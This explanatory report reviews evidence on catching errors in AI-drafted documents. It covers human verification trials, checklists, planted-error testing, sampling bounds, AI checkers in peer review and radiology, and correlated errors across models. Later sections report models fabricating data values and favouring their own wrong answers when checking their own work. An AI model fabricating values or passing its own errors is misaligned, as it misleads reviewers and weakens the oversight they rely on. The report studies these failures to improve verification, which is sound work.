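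Independent extraction probably helps, but not by much. Some of the remaining 15% may be differences of interpretation, because two investigators produced the answer key in the 2019 trial.

In both experiments, people checked other people's work. For AI drafts, Gartlehner breaks down the errors that remained in the trial on six medical reviews. People in one arm verified what an AI had extracted, while those in the other did all the work themselves.

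| Error remaining | AI extraction, human verification | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Excluding missing data, both arms had wrong values in about 3.3% of elements, so the AI-assisted arm's small lead came mostly from omitting less data. The fabricated values are the most worrying errors. Looking them up in the paper should expose them, yet about 75 got past the verifiers, who presumably didn't look up every value. The AI-assisted arm was not always quicker. In the review of nerve blocks after heart and chest surgery, its median time per study was 85 minutes, compared with 60 for people alone.

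A reviewer who has to fill in the values themselves can't skip the source. *Evaluating the AI Tool "Elicit" as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer* (Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) compared a person's extractions with those of Elicit, an AI tool for research reviews, on 602 data points from 43 studies. The person got 86.7% right and Elicit 81.4%. Whenever the two gave the same answer, it was correct.

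If two correct answers always count as the same, the person and Elicit must have agreed on between 68% and 81% of the data points. Someone would then need to recheck only the remaining fifth to a third. One person still extracts everything, so the arrangement saves only a second person's time. The perfect record for agreed answers may also overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers settled the correct answers by consensus, and if they started from the two extractions, they could have missed an error that both shared.

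### Instructions that name the error

A checklist can direct a reviewer to a comparison she would otherwise skip. In a 2010 simulation, ten nurses from a hospital's chemotherapy unit checked infusion pumps that another nurse had programmed. Each nurse checked seven pumps with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a revised one, amid the usual interruptions.

| Planted error | Caught with old list | Caught with new list |
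|---|---|---|
| Wrong pump setting | 51 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Wrong patient | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Drug label differs from the order | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Order unsuitable for the patient | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The published totals are 38% with the old list and 55% with the new one, but these counts give 48% and 58%. The new list did better either way. By the counts, it caught 13 more errors overall, which equals its gain on patient identity errors alone.

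The old form included an instruction to check the patient's armband, but it was at the top, outside the numbered steps, and nurses routinely ignored it. The new list made this check a separate step and specified that nurses should compare the record number and name. The step for labels and orders remained vague about which details to compare, and nurses still missed 8 of the 20 mismatches.

To help nurses catch unsuitable orders, the designers added a stop sign and asked whether the order made sense given everything the nurse knew. This didn't help. To judge that, the nurse has to stop matching numbers and think about chemotherapy protocols, and the researchers suggest making this a separate task.

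The researchers had also rearranged the list so that nurses would copy the pump's settings before seeing the prescription. This did not change how often nurses detected wrong settings. The researchers concluded that they had only moved the problem to the comparison step, where a nurse who had copied a wrong setting accurately could still see what she expected. Double entry avoids this because a program compares the entries.

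The new list took no longer to use, at just under two minutes per pump. Only ten nurses took part, but they already knew the old list from daily work, which should have favoured it.

The experiment involved no AI, but its lesson is easy to apply to AI drafts. "Check the figures" is as vague as the step for labels. A better step would have the reviewer write down, for each margin, the quarter it covers and whether the announcement calls it adjusted. That would have led her to the error in Bing's 37.4%. To catch omissions, the list could include what every document of that kind must contain, such as a diagnosis in a clinical note. The list only covers errors someone has foreseen, so reviewers need to add steps as they find new kinds.

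### Practice at the work, and somebody in the room

People who review AI drafts may gradually stop doing the work themselves. Similarly, when auditing firms moved basic tasks to distant service centres, junior staff had to review work they had never learned to prepare. Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development*, tested whether preparing similar work first makes people better reviewers.

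The analysis covered 67 accounting students. Some first carried out audit tests on a company's investments, while others reviewed the same tests in finished form. All of them then reviewed a second company's papers, which contained eight planted errors. Five were mechanical, such as an adjustment with its debit and credit reversed, and three were conceptual, such as a bond in the wrong accounting category. About half the students worked alone. The others shared a room with a woman playing an audit manager, and they knew she would not review their work.

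| First task | Mechanical errors found alone, of 5 | Mechanical errors found with the manager present, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Prepared | 0.26 | 1.14 |

In Carrasco's study, students who had prepared the work caught more errors only if they also reviewed it with someone else. The 14 students who did both found about 16 mechanical errors between them, compared with the four or five expected at the other groups' rate. Carrasco's abstract reports a general improvement from preparation, but students who had prepared the work and then reviewed it alone did no better than the rest. The result depends on about a dozen extra errors caught, so it needs repeating before an office reorganises its reviews around it. Neither preparing the work nor reviewing with someone else had a detectable effect on conceptual errors, and even the best group found only a fifth of all the errors.

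The proposed explanation is that people associate a superior's presence with being judged, so they try harder, and extra effort helps most on a familiar task. The newer nurses, by contrast, caught fewer errors beside a colleague. But that colleague shared the check, whereas the manager left the student solely responsible. Carrasco also cites a 2004 study by Brazel and colleagues, in which auditors who expected to discuss their work face to face made better judgements but took longer. A manager could ask the reviewer of an AI draft to explain a few of her checks in person. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it may be a stronger incentive than the small bonus that made no difference in the emissions experiment.

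Seniority by itself is a poor guide to who should check numbers. Carrasco cites one study in which junior auditors found more mechanical errors than their seniors, and another in which seniors found more than managers. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes an experiment in which people extracting medical data made errors in 24% to 28% of items, regardless of experience. An organisation may do best to give the line-by-line check to a junior who still does some of the work by hand, and leave questions of judgement to the manager.

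### Planting errors in everyday work

Real bombs and guns almost never appear in passengers' bags, so many airports use software that in effect plants errors throughout the day, by projecting a stored X-ray image of a weapon onto the image of a real bag. The screener finds out soon afterwards whether she caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that this makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, and lets the airport measure each person's detection rate. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

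Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the projected weapons. That may overstate how well they would detect real ones, because some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, a sample that included extra missed ones. After correction for those extras, 34% of images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. A screener who learns to spot the flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons. The study measured only realism, so it provides no evidence that projecting images helps screeners catch more real threats.

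An organisation could also plant known errors in AI drafts, though no published trial seems to have tried this in routine work. It looks like a promising way to measure reviewers. Ten planted errors in each of ten long drafts would supply the 100 or so needed for a rough estimate of a detection rate. The effect on reviewers' alertness is harder to predict, because ten planted errors would make errors eleven times as common in a draft with one real error but only 1.5 times as common in a draft with 20. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, including numbers taken from a neighbouring row of the source.

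Unlike a projected gun, which exists only on the screen, a wrong dose planted in a patient's record is a real error. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of the errors in a draft with 20 real errors and ten planted ones. She will miss six real errors and three planted ones, so the test raises the number missed from six to nine. The organisation therefore needs a list of every planted value, kept separate from the draft, and software that restores the original values and blocks release until it has done so.

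Restoring the planted figures after the review can still leave errors in the document. A reviewer who sees that a total no longer matches a planted figure may change the total to match, much as people using double entry made their two entries agree. Restoring the figure would then leave the total wrong. The original figure may also have been wrong, and the reviewer never saw it. It is safer to plant errors in a copy of a draft that the organisation has already checked and released, and to slip the copy into the reviewer's queue. Nobody will use the reviewed copy, so a missed error does no harm, but the reviewer spends time on a document that needs no review.

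### Dividing four hours among 1,000 values

Most reviewers don't have 13 hours to check a draft with 1,000 values, let alone 19. A reviewer with four hours could check 300 values at 48 seconds each, the pace of the emissions experiment. If the draft had 60 values that could do serious harm and she chose which values to check at random, she would leave about 42 of those 60 unchecked.

Instead, she can start with those 60 values and fill in each one from the source before looking at the draft. This takes 45% more time per value, or about 70 minutes in total. In the remaining 170 minutes, she can check about 210 randomly chosen values from the other 940 in the ordinary way.

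Research reviews already divide their effort this way. Cochrane's standards require two independent extractions for outcome data, which determine a review's conclusions, but only recommend them for background details about each study. The 2019 trial concluded that independent extraction may be necessary only for complex items. The harm an error could cause and the complexity of an item are different criteria, but numbers often meet both. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the protocol for that trial, mentions pilot data in which numerical results had the most errors.

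The random sample has a different purpose from the full check. It corrects few errors, but it shows how bad the unchecked values could be. If a share p of the values is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen values are all correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

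p ≈ 3/n.

If the reviewer finds no errors in 210 values, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/210, or about 1.4%. That still allows for about 13 wrong values among the 940. If she finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/210, or 2.2%.

The rule assumes that she catches every error in the sample. If she catches only 70%, some of the values she passed may be wrong, and the bound becomes 3/(0.7n). Finding no errors in her 210 values would then rule out only error rates above 2.0%, instead of those above 1.4%.

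| Error rate to rule out | Clean values needed, if the check is perfect | Clean values needed, if it catches 70% of errors | Hours for the perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 86 | 0.8 |
| 2% | 150 | 214 | 2 |
| 1% | 300 | 429 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,286 | 40 |

The slower, more accurate method is therefore worth using on the sample as well, if there is time. Sampling can't replace a full check of drug doses, as the last row also shows. An error rate of one wrong dose in 1,000 may be too high, and ruling it out would take a sample of 3,000 values with no errors.

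The person and Elicit agreed on somewhere between 410 and 490 answers, and all of them were correct. By the same rule, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.7%. The true bound is probably higher, because each study supplied about 14 data points, which may share the same source of confusion.

Errors in AI drafts can cluster. If the AI reads a table column of 30 values as the wrong year, all 30 will be wrong, and a sample that misses the table won't reveal the problem. The reviewer can guard against this by checking at least one value from every table, and the whole table if that value is wrong. She can also combine results from similar drafts, so that 30 correct values from each of ten drafts count as 300. This works only while the AI and the type of document stay the same, so she has to restart the count after a model upgrade.

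## Can an AI checker catch what people miss?

An AI checker is a second AI system that compares a draft with its source record and flags suspected errors for a person to judge. The person looks up only the flagged values instead of, say, all 1,000 in a long draft. AI checkers have caught many errors that people missed, though they are poor at detecting omissions. But nobody seems to have published a trial comparing how many errors reviewers of AI drafts catch with and without a current checker's flags.

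Many existing tests also give the checker only the finished document, without the source record. The checker looks for contradictions, faulty arithmetic and claims that conflict with its training data. That could expose a total that doesn't add up, but not Bing's figure of 37.4% for Gap's adjusted gross margin, which contradicts only the company's announcement.

### A hundred planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for the models, so Litvak wrote subtler errors, some by deleting text, such as the sentence in one paper explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. General-purpose models and two commercial review tools then reviewed the papers, and another AI judged which comments matched a planted error. The table gives each company's best result.

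| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | 30 | 125 | Subscription |

Together, the general-purpose models caught 91 errors, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times caught no more errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

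All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. If the systems' misses had been independent, the eleven entries in Litvak's ranking would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors between them.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. Of GPT-5.5's 512 comments, at most 71 or so concerned planted errors, and the others may be real faults in the original papers or mistakes by the model. The eleven entries made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Judging them at a minute each would take a person about six hours per paper. The 93 is therefore the most that pooling could have achieved, and a busy reviewer would get less from it. Litvak also checked only a sample of the planted errors by hand. Litvak ran the systems between March and June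 2026, so newer models may do better.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, tested whether an AI checker's flags were right. The checker uses GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, then to re-examine each suspected mistake and discard false alarms. The researchers confirmed 263 of 316 flags, or 83%. They judged the flags themselves, and chose papers in which the checker had found at least one potentially serious mistake, so the rate may be lower elsewhere.

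To test an AI checker, researchers planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics and formulas (66.7%), followed by tables and figures (61.9%), text (55.9%) and cross-references (53.8%). With so few errors of each kind, these differences could be due to chance.

One error an AI checker caught in a published paper was a dataset described as having 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million. The model had no search tool, so the right figure must have come from its training data. A checker can't catch errors in a company's latest results this way, because those figures are too recent to be in its training data.

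### Giving the checker the source

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some errors misreported another paper's findings. A checker can verify these only by reading or recalling the cited paper. The researchers' own checker, Skepthical, has to retrieve the cited papers. In astrophysics, it caught 47% of these errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning, it had no advantage, apparently because the other models had already learned the literature.

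Tools helped with numbers too. The coding agent Claude Code, following detailed instructions, caught 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by writing and running small programs to check the numbers.

Older models could miss most errors even when they had the source. In late 2024, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of extracted data and the documents it came from (*Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, 2025). The model found two of 39 deliberate errors. The newer Claude model in Lijo's experiment caught every error in the lines it looked up, although it often looked up nothing when told that errors were rare. It also had an easier task, because it read single lines of accounts instead of five documents at a time.

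### Telling the checker what to look for

A model asked only to review a document may not check its numbers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, two models reviewed papers with and without an added instruction to compare the numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, and the descriptions of figures with the figures themselves. The instruction clearly helped, raising detection of planted errors from 12.1% to 22.2%. Both models were much weaker than today's best, so the rates are weak evidence of what current models can do.

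Stronger models may need less prompting. Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence request for a referee's report with 978 lines of instructions. On the astrophysics papers, the detection rate rose from 12% to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37% to 53% for Claude Opus 4.7, but barely changed for GPT-5.5, from 60.5% to 61.3%.

An instruction can also make a checker flag more texts without making it better at telling faulty texts from correct ones. Fox and colleagues found this with a checker they tested on 300 medical texts, about half of which contained an error. When they told it to look for missing information as well, the share of faulty texts it flagged rose from 88% to 97%, but the share of correct texts it flagged also rose, from 53% to 73%.

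Changing the checker's task works better for catching omissions than changing the wording. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one in which they had removed, added or altered something. They had eight versions of a checker score the notes using the transcript of the consultation. The versions scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

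The researchers then had the AI list the facts in the transcript and check one by one whether the note contained them. When the AI did this in separate steps, it flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 3% of the sound ones. When it followed the same procedure in a single prompt, it flagged 37% and 6%, respectively. Both versions failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example, when a doctor's conclusion mentioned an examination finding that the examination section left out.

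A list gives the checker specific things to look for, as a list of blanks does for a person. Litvak's systems had no source to build such a list from, though they could have used a standard list of what every psychology paper should disclose.

### How many of the flags are real?

When errors are rare, even a good checker can produce mostly false alarms. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 radiology reports. The simplest checker left 192 reports for a person to review, and only 6.3% of its flags were right. Another version first extracted the relevant parts of each report and then, as a last step, had the AI verify its own flags. It left 88 reports to review, and 15.9% of its flags were right. Both versions found between 12 and 14 errors, so the extra steps cut the number of reports to review by more than half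 without reducing the number of errors found.

An AI checker can be better than searching at random even if most of the text it flags is correct. *PremiseCheck* (2026) tested a program on reviewers' comments on scientific papers, where 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. Errors were two to three times as common among the comments the program rated most suspicious, so a person would find one in roughly every seven to ten flagged comments, compared with one in 21 chosen at random.

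In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, 83% of the flags were right, but the papers had about five flags each, so that figure is a poor guide to the share that would be right in a clean draft.

### People alone, AI alone and people with AI

Radiology has the most direct comparisons between people and AI. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a 2024 study in which Gertz and colleagues planted errors in 200 reports. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors, senior radiologists caught 89.3%, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest person took 25.1 seconds.

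In a newer comparison, the AI did much better than the radiologists. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, gave the same 300 reports to the AI model Qwen3 and three radiologists. The reports contained 335 real errors from a Chinese hospital, such as "left" for "right" or a conclusion that contradicted the description.

| Reviewer | Errors found and correctly classified | Average time per report |
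|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 96% | 6 seconds |
| Radiologist with 10 years' experience | 67% | 56 seconds |
| Radiologist with 6 years' experience | 53% | 61 seconds |
| Radiologist with 3 years' experience | 45% | 68 seconds |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the AI's lead. Reviewers got credit for finding an error only if they also put it in the right one of five categories, so the radiologists may have noticed some errors but misclassified them. They also worked without the images or the patient's history, which they would normally have. Still, 4.6% of the 95,582 reports in the study contained an error. Senior radiologists at this hospital routinely review their juniors' reports, so a person had presumably already missed most of these errors.

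Not every model does this well. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) report that these two older models failed to catch such errors in radiology reports.

None of these radiologists saw the AI's flags. The best evidence on people who do see flags comes from an OpenAI experiment on computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to plant bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Other programmers then reviewed the code, alone or starting from an AI critic's comments.

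The AI critic caught substantially more bugs than programmers working alone, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Programmers who started from the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as it did by itself but reported fewer that didn't exist, so they helped mainly by removing its false alarms. If anything, the test put the AI at a disadvantage, because the programmers who planted the bugs tried to choose ones that an AI critic sometimes missed.

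### What happens to the text without flags?

The programmers often kept or deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own. They may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the comments, or there may have been little more to find. To find out which, researchers would have to take the bugs the critic missed and compare how many of them people catch with and without its comments.

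The breast-screening experiment made that comparison for cancers. Take again a reviewer with its detection rates, 71% without AI prompts and 39% for what the prompts miss, who confirms 95% of the flagged errors. If the checker flags 71% of the errors, as the best system did in Litvak's test, the final result depends on how she treats the rest of the draft:

| How the reviewer treats unflagged text | Errors caught |
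|---|---|
| Reads it as carefully as she would without a checker | 88% |
| Reads it less carefully, as in the breast-screening experiment | 79% |
| Ignores it | 67% |

Without a checker, she would catch 71% of the errors, so the flags help unless she almost stops reading everything else. The calculation assumes flagged and unflagged errors are equally hard for her to find. If the checker mostly flags errors she would have caught anyway, it helps less.

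Ignoring unflagged text can still be a sensible use of limited time. Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated reviews of applications for American food benefits in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. In the simulation, having staff check the AI's flags first, without searching those cases further, corrected more payment errors for the same staff time than giving the riskiest cases a broader check.

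The staff time needed to correct each error depends on how accurate the flags are. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags mark real errors, that staff correct 80% of those errors, and that each flag takes five minutes to check. Staff would spend about 8 minutes per corrected error. If only 15.9% of flags marked real errors, as with the better radiology checker, they would spend 39 minutes.

The simulation also assumes that the AI can't flag errors that leave no trace in the documents, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Staff will not find these errors by checking flags.

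Checking the most important values before seeing the flags might reduce their influence, but the studies of AI checkers have not tested it.

### Do the drafter and the checker miss the same errors?

A model that checks its own draft may accept its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images, then judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each model was in general, every model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own as when it was another model's.

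Even when the models answered the question again without seeing their first attempt, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. An independent check by the same model may therefore repeat the original misunderstanding.

Asking a narrower question helped. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. For Gap's gross margin, the model might check whether the announcement labels 37.4% as adjusted or unadjusted, without seeing the draft's label.

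*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by a model from another family, meaning a separately developed line of models, often helped more than self-checking. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this on 30 pieces written by Claude (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57%.

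GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, since it found 43% of the errors in a single review. On the texts where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring may also have undercounted the errors Claude caught, because it matched keywords against error descriptions in Korean and Claude wrote many of its reviews in English.

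AI models with different names can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, especially when they came from the same developer or were more accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection between the models.

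Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a different family may help less than expected. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the familiar result for independent checks, and the second is what shared blind spots add.

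In one test, the correlation between two models' errors (ρ) averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both accept 4.2% of them when the models share a family and 3.3% when they don't. Using a checker from the same family that accepts only 5% lowers that share to 2.9%. When an organisation chooses a checker, its accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who made it.

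The measured benefit of mixing model families was also small. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another method, mixing families slightly raised the rate, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both models judged a fixed list of claims in these tests, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more closely linked when one model checks text that another has written.

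A person's findings are likely to differ from an AI checker's more than a second AI's would. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers. Criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people, and no person had raised about a quarter of the AI's points. The criticisms were of all kinds, and many were matters of judgement, so the overlap could be quite different for wrong values.
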